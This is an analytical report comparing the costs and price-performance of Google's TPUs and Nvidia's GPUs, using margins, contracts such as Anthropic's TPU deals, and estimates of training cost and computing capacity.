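Margins matter more when comparing chips. Nesov's $14 billion for Nvidia's margin comes to $35,000 per GPU, or $0.80 an hour over five years. Without it, a GB200 would cost $1.49 an hour instead of $2.29, and Ironwood's peak performance per dollar at Google would fall from 1.65 times the GB200's to about 1.07 times. Nvidia's margin therefore explains most of the difference in price-performance between the two chips. Ironwood's cost still includes Broadcom's margin, so removing both margins would leave Ironwood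 further ahead than removing Nvidia's alone.

Broadcom charges its margin on the TPU itself, the most expensive part of the system. Nvidia charges a margin on its GPUs and also on the processors, switches, network cards, memory and cables around them. Nishball and colleagues write that Nvidia sold the memory on GB300 boards at a gross margin of about 75%, so memory that cost Nvidia $1 cost the customer $4. They consider a 60% margin reasonable for Rubin's system memory, which comes in removable modules that Nvidia can price separately. At that margin, the customer would pay $2.50. When memory prices rise, such margins multiply the increase for Nvidia's customers.

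Google is further reducing what it pays in supplier margins, but less so for training. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reports that Broadcom still handles the eighth-generation training chip, while MediaTek, a cheaper Taiwanese designer, handles the inference chip. According to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, both chips now run alongside Google's own Axion processors, so Google avoids paying another company's margin on those processors.

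Lower margins have also influenced the design of TPUs. Patel and Kostovic (2023) argue in *TPUv5e* that a customer who has paid Nvidia's price wants the most performance from each chip, even if it uses more power. Power and networking make up a larger share of total cost for a TPU than for an Nvidia GPU, so Google chose smaller chips that use less power.

### Useful life, electricity and financing

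The earlier calculation for a GB200 also works for an Ironwood that a developer buys for $25,000. Adding 26% for networking and storage, as for the GB200, brings the capital cost to $31,500. At 1.2 kW of site power, the total is $1.16 an hour, close to the $1.21 implied by Ibarra and colleagues. The table changes one assumption at a time, with a return of 9% unless stated otherwise.

| Assumption | GB200, dollars per hour | Ironwood, dollars per hour | Ratio |
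|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.10 | 1.16 | 1.8 |
| Both last three years | 3.06 | 1.71 | 1.8 |
| Both last seven years | 1.84 | 1.01 | 1.8 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | 2.24 | 1.23 | 1.8 |
| Both owners need a 15% return | 2.50 | 1.37 | 1.8 |
| Ironwood needs 1.65 kW of site power | 2.10 | 1.27 | 1.7 |
| GB200 lasts four years, Ironwood six | 2.52 | 1.09 | 2.3 |
| GB200 lasts six years, Ironwood four | 1.99 | 1.40 | 1.4 |
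| GB200's owner needs 15%, Ironwood's 5% | 2.50 | 1.01 | 2.5 |

Useful life has the largest effect on the cost of either chip. Epoch AI finds the same for a whole site. The site costs $8.5 billion a year, which rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. But changing the useful life of both chips equally leaves the ratio of their costs almost the same, because equipment makes up a similar share of each, 71% for the GB200 and 75% for the Ironwood. An error in the price of electricity would hardly matter.

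Assuming different lifetimes for the two chips has a much larger effect. The ratio rises from 1.8 to 2.3 if the TPU lasts six years and the GPU four, and falls to 1.4 if those lifetimes are reversed. The lifetime that matters is how long a chip is worth running, which can end before the hardware fails. Once an owner has paid for a GB200, running it costs about $0.61 an hour for building and electricity, so it is worth keeping until a newer chip can do the same work for less than that, including the newer chip's purchase price. An owner short of power may replace it sooner to free up power for a more efficient chip.

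Financing costs differ between companies. Google can pay for chips from its own profits, while smaller cloud companies depend on lenders and outside investors. In 2023, Patel and Nishball assumed that such a company would borrow at 13% interest, and Nishball and colleagues use a return of 15.6% for a typical GB300 project. Part of Google's advantage over a developer that rents from a small cloud company would therefore remain even if Google bought Nvidia's GPUs.

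### Rubin and the eighth-generation TPUs

Nvidia's Rubin costs more per hour than any earlier GPU but much less per unit of FP8 performance. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, estimate that Rubin costs its owner $3.57 an hour. The next table shows each chip's 2026 cost divided by its peak performance.

| Chip and owner | Dollars per hour | Per 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, BF16 | Per 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, FP8 |
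|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 1.86 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| GB300 | 2.31 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Rubin | 3.57 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Ironwood, developer that buys | 1.21 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Ironwood, Google | 1.03 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

On paper, Rubin is cheaper than Ironwood in FP8, even at Google's internal cost, and far more expensive in BF16. In actual training on DeepSeek-V3 in November's MLPerf round, Rubin did about 2.4 times as much work per chip-hour as Ironwood, but its hourly cost is 3.0 times what Ironwood costs a buyer and 3.5 times what it costs Google. Ironwood therefore did 1.2 times as much training per dollar for a customer and 1.4 times as much for Google. Engineers have had little time to tune software for Rubin, so Ironwood's lead may not last.

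Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles many of Nvidia's racks, has separately estimated Rubin's cost. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports up to 3,557 racks per gigawatt at $9.1 million each, with a power bill of $1.3 billion a year and depreciation six times that. Power and depreciation together come to $4.06 per GPU-hour before financing costs, 14% above SemiAnalysis' figure. The rack count implies 256,000 Rubin GPUs per gigawatt, far fewer than the 400,000 Nvidia projects. With Foxconn's GPU count, Rubin's FP8 performance per gigawatt is only about 1.2 times Ironwood's best case, instead of 1.8 times.

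Nvidia may raise Rubin's price. Nishball and colleagues calculate that a cloud company must charge at least $4.92 an hour to earn its usual return on Rubin, and that a customer could pay up to $12.25 an hour before GB300 became cheaper for the same FP8 performance. They estimate that Nvidia could raise server prices by about 40% and still leave both cloud companies and customers better off than with GB300. That increase would restore some of the TPU's advantage.

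TPU 8t has 36% of Rubin's FP4 peak, so at equal utilisation it would match Rubin's cost per FLOP at $1.29 an hour:

**$3.57 × (12.6 ÷ 35) = $1.29**

If TPU 8t cost the same per hour as Ironwood, Google would get 1.25 times as much peak performance per dollar as an owner of Rubin GPUs, and a developer that buys TPUs would get 1.06 times as much. Ironwood's advantage over GB300 is larger, at 2.1 times for Google and 1.8 times for a developer that buys TPUs. To keep as large an advantage with the new chips, Google would need much higher utilisation than Rubin's owners or a lower hourly cost than Ironwood's.

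## What prices, contracts and buyers' choices show

Price data and contracts provide a check on cost models, which estimate what a chip should cost. Google's Trillium chip offers about six times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's H100 in a comparison based on what Google pays for the chip, but a fifth as much as Nvidia's GPUs in one based on Google's list price for renting it. Outsiders' estimates of Anthropic's contract for Google's Ironwood chip imply a price-performance advantage of about 1.6 times over Nvidia's GB300 at equal utilisation. A gap of that size can last because customers cannot get enough TPUs to replace their GPUs.

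### Where the sixfold figure comes from

In August 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of peak performance per dollar for the main AI chips. The scores below are relative to the H100 at its 2025 price, which scores 1. The last column shows the price per chip that each score implies, given the chip's specifications.

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Price used | Implied price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | Sale price | $26,000 |
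| GB200 | 1.76 | Sale price | $37,000 |
| GB300 | 2.33 | Sale price | $42,000 |
| Trillium (TPU v6e) | 5.88 | Google's procurement cost | $4,100 |

Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so an FP4 rate counts the same as an FP8 rate half as high. This raises GB300's score, because its FP4 peak is three times its FP8 peak. In FP8 alone, its score would be about 1.55, lower than GB200's.

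The kind of price used matters much more. Nvidia sells its chips, so Epoch AI uses the sale price. Google and Amazon build theirs mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI estimates what they pay their manufacturing partners. Amazon's Trainium2 also scores above 4 on that basis, while no Nvidia chip in the table reaches 2.4. Epoch AI warns that this method makes Google's and Amazon's chips look like better value than they would at the price an outside buyer would probably pay.

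Nvidia's margin could account for all of Trillium's lead over GB200, which went on sale at about the same time. If Nvidia earns its company-wide gross margin of about 75% on a GB200, the chip costs Nvidia about a quarter of its sale price. At that cost, GB200 would score about 7.0, more than Trillium. On the same assumption, the H100 would score 4.0, and Trillium's lead over it would fall from 5.9 times to 1.5 times. These figures are rough because margins differ between products and Google's cost still includes Broadcom's margin, but they show that the sixfold lead is weak evidence of which company designs the more efficient chip.

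The scores also leave out the cost of the server, network, building and electricity. Including these would narrow the gap because both chips need them. If they added $15,000 per chip for both, Trillium's lead over the H100 would fall from 5.9 times to 2.0 times, even when comparing Google's procurement cost with Nvidia's sale price.

### The Anthropic contract

Anthropic's October 2025 contract gives a better idea of what a customer pays. Alba, Ludlow and Metz (2025), in *Google to supply AI chips to Anthropic in multibillion-dollar deal*, put its value only at tens of billions of dollars. Google declined to explain how Anthropic would pay. The prices per chip therefore come from Patel and colleagues, who put the 400,000 purchased Ironwoods at $25,000 each and the rent for the other 600,000 at about $42 billion in total:

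**Rental: $42 billion ÷ 600,000 = $70,000 per chip**

**Hourly rent: $70,000 ÷ (5 years × 8,760 hours) = $1.60**

Ironwood's purchase price covers finished racks, so it should be compared with the price of a finished Nvidia rack. A GB200 rack costs $3.1 million for 72 chips, or about $43,000 per chip. At that price, Ironwood provides 1.6 times as much peak FP8 performance per dollar of equipment as the GB200.

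The rent is higher than the purchase price because it also covers running costs and Google's profit. Google's cost of $1.28 an hour comes to $56,000 per chip over five years, which leaves Google $14,000, or 20% of the rent. Patel and colleagues calculate that this is a higher margin than cloud companies earn on most large GPU contracts, because the price those companies pay for GPUs includes Nvidia's margin.

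The $1.60 hourly rent is an estimate, and its agreement with the $42 billion total shows only that both assume five years. As a partial check, Google's accounts show that its cloud division's backlog of signed contracts grew by $49 billion that quarter. If Anthropic's 600,000 chips accounted for all of that growth, the rent would be $1.86 an hour, and Ironwood's advantage over GB300 at equal utilisation would fall from 1.6 times to 1.3.

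Anthropic has since ordered far more. Anthropic (2026) announced "multiple gigawatts" of further TPU capacity starting in 2027, and Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* gives the amount as 3.5 GW, citing Broadcom's securities filing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) collects Anthropic's largest commitments from the prospectus for its planned share sale.

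| Supplier | Hardware | Amount (billions of dollars) | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | about 161.2 | Five-year leases |
| Google | TPUs | at least 114.5 | 2026 to 2033 |
| Google and others | TPUs | 125–150 (estimated) | Delivered 2028 to 2031 |
| Amazon | Trainium and other chips | at least 110 | 2026 to 2036 |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | up to 120.5 | Into 2029 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | at least 44.9 | 2026 to 2033 |
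| Nscale | Nvidia Rubin | up to 44.6 | Into 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | about 41.3 | Into 2034 |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | more than 20 | From 2027 |

TPUs make up just over half of the total and Nvidia's GPUs a little under a third. The price per chip can't be worked out from these amounts, because they mix minimums, maximums and estimates, and the prospectus doesn't state how many chips or gigawatts they cover. If Broadcom's leases covered exactly 3.5 GW, the equipment would cost $9.2 billion per gigawatt each year. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* gives $6 billion to $7 billion for Nvidia's servers and networking. The higher figure doesn't mean TPUs are worse value, because the leases also include some capacity from 2026, memory prices have risen steeply since 2025, and a gigawatt of new TPUs does more work.

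### List prices and contract prices

Few rental prices for either kind of chip are public. The table below includes list prices and prices from large contracts. The last column shows each price divided by the chip's peak BF16 throughput.

| Chip | Dollars per hour | Kind of price | Per 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 11.06 | Google's list price, 2026 | 11.2 |
| TPU v5p | 4.20 | Google's list price, 2026 | 9.2 |
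| Trillium | 2.70 | Google's list price, 2025 | 2.9 |
| GB300 | 3.50 | Five-year contract, 2026 | 1.4 |
| Rubin | 3.58–5.59 | Six-year contract, 2026 (derived) | 0.9–1.4 |
| Ironwood | 1.60 | Five-year contract, 2025 (estimated) | 0.7 |

List prices are a poor guide to what large developers pay. Google lists an H100 at more than nine times the $1.17 an hour that SemiAnalysis estimates the chip costs a large cloud company. Renting out a Trillium at $2.70 an hour recovers its implied $4,100 procurement cost in about nine weeks.

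The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis used the $2.70 list price when it found that Trillium did a fifth as much inference per dollar as Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues object that no major TPU customer pays close to the list price, and that the test ran on public software only a couple of months old. A test at list prices may still be right for small customers who would pay them.

The Rubin price comes from a contract reported by the news site Forkast, in which Anthropic pays $10 billion over six years for 133 MW of capacity in Norway. An hour on one Rubin GPU costs $3.58 if each gigawatt powers 400,000 GPUs, which is Nvidia's figure, or $5.59 if it powers 256,000, which is Foxconn's. Those prices are 2.2 to 3.5 times Ironwood's estimated rent, and Rubin did 2.4 times as much work per chip-hour in November's MLPerf round. Training on Ironwood would therefore give 0.9 to 1.5 times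 as much work per dollar as training on Rubin. The contract is too vague to show which is cheaper, but it does not support a twofold advantage for Ironwood over Nvidia's newest chip.

### TPU sales up to December 2026

Meta has joined Anthropic as a large TPU customer. In February 2026 it agreed to rent TPUs for several years at a cost of billions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs*. It was also considering buying TPUs for its own data centres from 2027. Days before the deal, Meta had announced plans to buy millions of GPUs from Nvidia and AMD.

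In October Oracle said it would offer TPUs in its cloud from 2027, the first large cloud company other than Google to do so. Google and the investment firm Blackstone are also setting up a cloud company to rent out TPUs, as ServerNews' *Oracle станет первым гиперскейлером, предлагающим Google TPU* (2026) reported. The next day The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026) reported that OpenAI intended to buy TPUs, though the terms were not yet final. By November Google had nearly 100 TPU customers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Expands AI Hardware Push With 2 New TPU Chips*.

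Most of the revenue from TPU sales is still to come. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Google* (2026) cites two investment banks' forecasts for TPU sales in 2027, $62.5 billion from TD Cowen and $99 billion from Wells Fargo. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the three months to October 2026, more than even the higher TPU forecast for a whole year. Most of Nvidia's customers therefore could not switch to TPUs in 2027, however good the value.

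### The argument from buyers' choices

A commenter on *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* argued that the two chips should be roughly equal in computing per unit of energy, because companies buy both in large quantities and nobody would buy one if the other were far better. The argument applies equally to computing per dollar. Epoch AI's spending data seem to support it. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's main chips accounted for 80% of the roughly $60 billion spent on the AI chips Epoch tracks, despite scoring far below Google's Trillium.

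Someone in the discussion replied, "Because it's what they can get", and suggested that a twofold difference in compute may matter less than a year's delay. They accepted that the chips might be close, and objected only to inferring this from purchases. The inference works only if buyers can get either chip when they need it and can run their software on both. OpenAI, for example, had to commit to its Abilene data centre in 2024, when Google probably could not offer a gigawatt of Ironwoods.

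Anthropic is a good test because it uses both kinds of chip and has engineers who know TPUs well, yet it has about $251 billion of Nvidia capacity on order. According to its prospectus, it lacks the computing capacity to meet customer demand, and short-term capacity usually costs more per unit. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes the company's expectation that future AI demand will be "limited principally by the availability of compute". A company this short of capacity buys any chip that earns more than it costs, even if another would be cheaper.

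The timing of the SpaceXAI contract fits this explanation. It was due to reach full capacity in December 2026, at about $3.1 billion a month, while much of the new TPU capacity arrives in 2027 or later. Anthropic can cancel it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The Nscale and Lambda contracts fit less well, because they run into 2033 and 2034 and are mostly hard to leave. Anthropic evidently expects Nvidia's chips to be worth having for years. It may want a second supplier as well as more capacity, since Google is its investor, supplier and competitor.

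### What keeps buyers from switching

Google is short of TPUs. *OpenAI wants to buy AI chips from Google* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Google's research teams have had to wait for them, and the company's finance chief said in July that Google would use more outside computing capacity while it built its own. Google's teams can't use the TPUs it sells or rents to competitors, so it has reason to limit sales even when they are profitable.

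Slow contracting adds to Google's shortage of power. Patel and colleagues report that Google can take up to three years after first talks to sign an agreement with a new data-centre company. To get around this, Google has the cloud company Fluidstack rent the buildings and promises to pay the rent if Fluidstack can't. Some of the buildings belong to cryptocurrency miners, who already have large electricity connections. The guarantee matters because a data-centre lease usually lasts 15 years or more, about three times the useful life of the chips, and lenders worry about who will pay the rent once the chips are no longer useful.

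Nvidia has invested in many of the smaller cloud companies that could host TPUs. Patel and colleagues list CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe, Together, Lambda, Firmus and Nscale, and argue that the investments discourage these companies from installing competing chips. Companies that do install them also risk getting fewer of Nvidia's newest GPUs. Lambda and Nscale hold large Anthropic contracts, so part of Anthropic's Nvidia spending may reflect what its hosts are willing to install. Oracle's decision to offer TPUs will weaken this barrier, but not before 2027.

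Google trains Gemini on TPUs, but it also buys Nvidia GPUs to rent to cloud customers who ask for them. These purchases show that customers want GPUs, not that GPUs are cheaper for Google's own work.

### The cost of moving software

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a programming framework that works best on Nvidia's GPUs. For a long time, Google gave its best TPU support to its own framework, JAX, and PyTorch users had to use a translation layer that behaved differently from what they were used to. Some research teams at Meta used TPUs this way from 2020, but few others at the company did, and Meta cancelled the contracts in 2023. Google had also kept its TPU compiler and its software for multi-pod training private, which made faults hard for customers to trace.

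Google has since built TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch treat a TPU as an ordinary device, and made it open source in October 2026. Patel and colleagues write that Google did the work mainly for Meta. TorchTPU makes code easier to run on TPUs, but Ibarra and colleagues note that the code still needs routines written for the chip to run fast. They expect a model whose dimensions suit a TPU to need weeks of work, while a model with unsuitable dimensions needs new routines before it can even match a GPU.

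Large developers can spread this cost over a much bigger computing bill. Suppose moving to TPUs takes $20 million of engineers' time and TPUs do 1.5 times as much work per dollar. The developer then saves a third of its computing bill, so it recovers the $20 million after moving work that would have cost $60 million on GPUs. Porting costs could easily explain why a university group or a small start-up stays on GPUs, but not why Anthropic still uses them, since it spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026.

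### How large a gap could last

Buyers' choices do limit how large the TPU's advantage could be. The commenter later made the weaker claim that buyers might accept a twofold disadvantage in price-performance but probably not a tenfold one. If TPUs gave customers ten times as much work per dollar, Anthropic could replace its $251 billion of Nvidia contracts with about $25 billion of TPUs. The remaining $226 billion would pay for extensive software rewrites and new power supply. Google could charge five times its current price and still offer twice the value of a GPU, so it would have a strong incentive to sell more. Even if Nvidia gave up its whole margin, a GB200's owner would get only 1.5 times as much work per dollar, so Nvidia couldn't match Google on price.

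A twofold gap is easier to sustain, but only while TPUs are scarce. Anthropic could in principle save about $125 billion by replacing its Nvidia contracts with TPU contracts, which would be reason enough to switch if Google had the chips to sell. Once TPU supply catches up with demand, buyers should move towards TPUs until Nvidia lowers its prices or Google raises its own. If the gap lasted through several years of plentiful supply, it would need another explanation, such as TPUs performing poorly on customers' models.

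This limit applies only to prices that outsiders can pay. No outside customer could buy a Trillium for $4,100, so buyers' choices aren't evidence against Epoch AI's sixfold figure. Google's internal advantage can be much larger than the one it offers customers, because it has little reason to pass on more than it needs to win their business.

### Nvidia's response to competition

Nvidia may already have responded to competition from TPUs. Patel and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% across its Nvidia chips before deploying a single TPU, just because it could threaten to buy them. They say Nvidia offered to invest in OpenAI instead of cutting prices, which would have lowered its margin and alarmed its shareholders. The Decoder later described the saving as "30 percent lower prices", although Patel and colleagues did not say Nvidia had cut its prices.

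When Nvidia invests in a developer that buys its GPUs, the developer saves money only if Nvidia overpays for the shares or other investors would have demanded worse terms. Suppose a developer buys $10 billion of GPUs and Nvidia buys $3 billion of the developer's shares. The developer spends 30% less of its own cash but gives up a stake in the company. If the shares are worth $3 billion, Nvidia has helped finance the purchase, and the GPUs cost as much as before.

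The claim that OpenAI did this without using TPUs is also doubtful, because TechRadar's *OpenAI pledges to buy Google AI chips* (2026) reports that OpenAI began renting Google's chips in 2025. The threat of switching could still have mattered if OpenAI rented only a few, but OpenAI was also developing its own chip with Broadcom, which also gave Nvidia a reason to offer better terms. Nvidia's gross margin was still about 75% in the quarter to October 2026, as would be expected whether it competes through investments or has made no concession at all.

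TPU suppliers now offer similar financing. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, reports a loan that could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion TPU lease and convert into Anthropic shares. Because suppliers of both chips lend to their customers or invest in them, the contract price no longer shows the full cost of the chips.

If OpenAI's 30% is a real saving, it removes most of the TPU's advantage for customers. Taking 30% off the whole hourly cost of a GB300 lowers it from $2.71 to $1.90. Ironwood, at $1.60, then does 1.1 times as much work per dollar at equal utilisation, or 1.2 times if the saving applies only to the equipment, which is about 71% of the GB300's cost. Google's own advantage over a developer with such terms falls from 2.0 times to between 1.4 and 1.5 times. An outsider comparing the two customers' contracts would then find the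 chips nearly equal in value, even though neither had become cheaper to make.

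## How the gap changes estimates of training cost and computing capacity

Few developers publish what a model cost to train or how much computing capacity they have, so outsiders estimate both. Assuming TPUs instead of GPUs changes these estimates by a factor of about two. Other unknowns usually matter more when estimating the cost of a single undisclosed model. But when Google is compared with a company that depends on Nvidia, the chip assumption can determine which one is estimated to have lower training costs or more computing capacity.

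### Where chip prices enter

Outsiders estimate a model's training cost by dividing its training FLOP by the effective FLOP that a dollar buys, and a company's computing capacity by multiplying its spending by that same quantity. If TPUs do twice as much work per dollar as GPUs, a model trained on them costs half as much, and a given budget buys twice the capacity. Capacity estimates that start from gigawatts depend on work per watt instead of price.

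Estimating training FLOP doesn't require chip prices. Where possible, Epoch AI multiplies a model's active parameters by its training tokens and by 6, the usual number of FLOP per parameter per token. This gives the same answer whichever chip the developer used. When the parameters or tokens are unknown, Epoch AI multiplies chip-hours by peak performance and utilisation, which requires knowing the type of chip but not its price. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, the first method gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, from 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, and the second gives 7.7 × 10²³, from 1.72 million A100-hours at 40% utilisation.

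Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most compute-intensive models. Outsiders then have to estimate training compute from benchmark scores or from guesses about the chips and the training time. Anyone who infers a model's FLOP from its developer's spending also has to know which chips the money bought, because the price of computing depends on the chip.

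### How researchers price models trained on TPUs

The main published method for estimating training costs comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which prices training runs in two ways. The most expensive TPU-trained model it covers is Gemini Ultra, the largest in Google's first Gemini family.

The simpler method multiplies chip-hours by a cloud rental price, normally the price with a three-year commitment. The other, which they prefer, counts the value the chips lose during the training run. They assume that a chip loses 28% of its value in a year because newer chips offer more performance per dollar, so it loses about 0.0037% of its starting value in each hour of training. They add the cost of electricity, which averaged 9% of the total, and leave out the cost of the building and the interest on loans.

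This amortised method needs a purchase price, and Google had never sold a TPU, so Cottier and colleagues estimated a low and a high price for each generation. The low price scales the estimated manufacturing cost of an H100 by the TPU's relative performance and age, which gives $2,200 for a TPU v4. The high price, $12,100, is that of a GPU with the same performance. They took the geometric mean, about $5,200, and multiplied it by 1.64 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network, both based on Nvidia systems, to get about $10,400 per installed chip.

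The estimated cost was $30 million for Gemini Ultra and $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, which ran on Nvidia GPUs. Which model cost more depends on the assumed TPU price. If electricity made up 9% of Gemini Ultra's cost, its total would be about $14 million at the low chip price and about $67 million at the high chip price.

Estimates based on cloud prices were on average twice as high as those from the amortised method, and cloud prices probably distort TPU costs more than GPU costs. Google's list price for a TPU v5p is about nine times the amortised cost of a new chip, if Google pays the $6,000 that Epoch AI estimates. For an H100 bought at $26,000, Google's list price is less than six times the amortised cost. The H100's purchase price already includes Nvidia's margin, whereas the v5p's includes only Broadcom's.

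Cottier and colleagues could check their methods against reported costs for only two models, both trained on GPUs. For OPT-175B, Meta's log implies a cost of $1.98 million, while the cloud method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, they inferred a true cost of about $1.2 million, which lay between their two estimates. Their 90% range for an amortised cost is wider for TPU-trained models (0.2 to 5 times the central figure) than for GPU-trained ones (0.3 to 4 times).

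The TPU prices may also have affected the study's main finding, that the cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4-fold a year. Without the TPU-trained models, growth was about threefold a year.

Epoch AI still uses the amortised method in its model database, where 225 of 3,731 entries include a cost. For its chip sales data, it now has a better way to infer TPU prices. It adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then adds Broadcom's margin, which it estimates at about 60%. This method gives a price of $3,400 for a TPU v4, a third less than in the 2024 study, which would lower Gemini Ultra's cost to about $21 million. For Ironwood, it gives $12,000, with a range of $9,800 to $14,700. Other analysts estimate $8,000 to $13,000.

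The Stanford AI Index published some of the cloud-price estimates in 2024. The research and development chapter of the 2026 edition uses Epoch AI's data on training compute but has no section on training cost.

### Two worked estimates

The following estimates price a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and convert a yearly budget of $10 billion into FLOP. Both assume FP8 training at 30% utilisation and 90% goodput on either chip, with no idle time. The chip-hours for the run are

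**Ironwood: 10²⁶ ÷ (4.61 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600 × 0.30 × 0.90) = 22.3 million**

**GB300: 10²⁶ ÷ (5.0 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600 × 0.30 × 0.90) = 20.6 million**

A full Ironwood pod of 9,216 chips would need about 100 days. SemiAnalysis estimated the hourly costs. The GB300 rental price is from 2026, and the other three figures are from 2025.

| Chip and kind of cost | Dollars per hour | Cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run | Chips for $10 billion a year | FLOP for $10 billion |
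|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood, five-year rent | 1.60 | $36 million | 710,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁸ |
| Ironwood, Google's own cost | 1.28 | $29 million | 890,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁸ |
| GB300, five-year rent | 3.50 | $72 million | 330,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| GB300, owner's cost | 2.71 | $56 million | 420,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁸ |

Timing may explain some of the twofold difference between the rented runs, because GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

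If both chips reached only 20% utilisation, each run would cost 50% more and the cost ratio would stay the same. If Ironwood alone reached 40%, the run on rented Ironwood chips would cost $27 million.

The number format is easy to get wrong. An outsider who used the BF16 peaks and kept utilisation at 30% would double every cost, giving $71 million for a run on rented chips. But Ironwood trained DeepSeek-V3 only 1.28 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, so a similar run in BF16 would cost about $46 million.

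The amortised method produces a wider gap. With Epoch AI's chip prices of $12,000 for Ironwood and $42,000 for GB300, the hardware for the run would cost Google about $20 million and a GB300 owner about $64 million. That is a ratio of 3.2, compared with 2.0 using SemiAnalysis' hourly costs. The method scales server and network costs with the price of the chip, although a cheaper chip doesn't necessarily need cheaper cables, and it leaves out the cost of the buildings that both chips need.

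The budget figures are totals for a year of training, so they are a much better guide to a company's capacity than to the size of any one of its models. No company spends its entire budget on training. In 2025 about half of OpenAI's spending on computing went to research and development, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 2.2 times the computing of its final run. With both adjustments, a $10 billion budget would leave 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for one final run on rented Ironwoods, or 3.2 × 10²⁷ on rented GB300s. The smaller figure is still about six times the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

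### H100-equivalents

To add up fleets of different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, regardless of price. An Ironwood counts as 2.3 H100e, a GB300 as 2.5 and Amazon's Trainium2 as 0.66.

The choice of number format changes estimates of computing capacity. A Rubin GPU counts as 8.8 H100 equivalents (H100e) by 8-bit speed but only 4.0 by 16-bit speed. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024), an earlier Epoch AI count, used 16-bit speeds.

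Epoch AI considers the unit most accurate for training, which depends mainly on arithmetic speed. The unit can be very inaccurate for inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

OpenAI's computing capacity can be estimated from either its power or its spending, because it uses mostly Nvidia chips, whose specifications and rental prices are known. Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million H100 equivalents from OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and 1.64 million from its reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending that year.

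For Anthropic, which uses Trainium, TPUs and GPUs, spending and power lead to different estimates of computing capacity. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but an OpenAI memo put its power capacity at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI relies mainly on the power figure and estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e. At OpenAI's cost per H100e, Anthropic's spending would have bought only about 730,000. Cheaper chips could explain the difference, but so could growth late in the year, different accounting or an error in a rival's memo. Over half of Anthropic's power probably went to Trainium, so the difference does not measure the TPU's advantage.

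For the 2025 fleets, the choice between TPUs and GPUs also affects power-based estimates of computing capacity less than it would for the newest chips. Epoch AI puts Google's fleet at about 1,010 H100e per megawatt and the Nvidia fleet at 945, a difference of 7%. Few Ironwoods, which do more work per watt, were in service in 2025.

### The different prices of a gigawatt

News reports often give a company's computing capacity in dollars or gigawatts, and both figures can mean several things. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* lists the different dollar amounts that can refer to one gigawatt of Nvidia-based computing.

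| Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10–15 billion | Buildings, cooling and power equipment |
| $30–35 billion | Servers, networking and labour |
| about $45 billion | All of the above |
| $9–11 billion a year | Use of the site, with capital costs spread over its life |
| $55–65 billion | A five-year contract, with the cloud company's profit |

A reported $10 billion could therefore be for the buildings alone or for a year's use of the whole site. A $300 billion contract might correspond to 5 GW of capacity, and a $27 billion site to 2 GW if that sum covers only the buildings. Confusing these kinds of figures can cause a sixfold error, far more than any plausible difference between chips.

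Gigawatt figures also differ in what they include. A gigawatt of GB200s is about 830,000 GPUs if it covers only the chips' own power limit, 480,000 if it covers all the computing equipment, and 400,000 if it also covers cooling and reserves, as at OpenAI's site in Abilene. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's 1.9 GW most likely refers to computing equipment. If it refers to whole sites, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e instead of 1.74 million.

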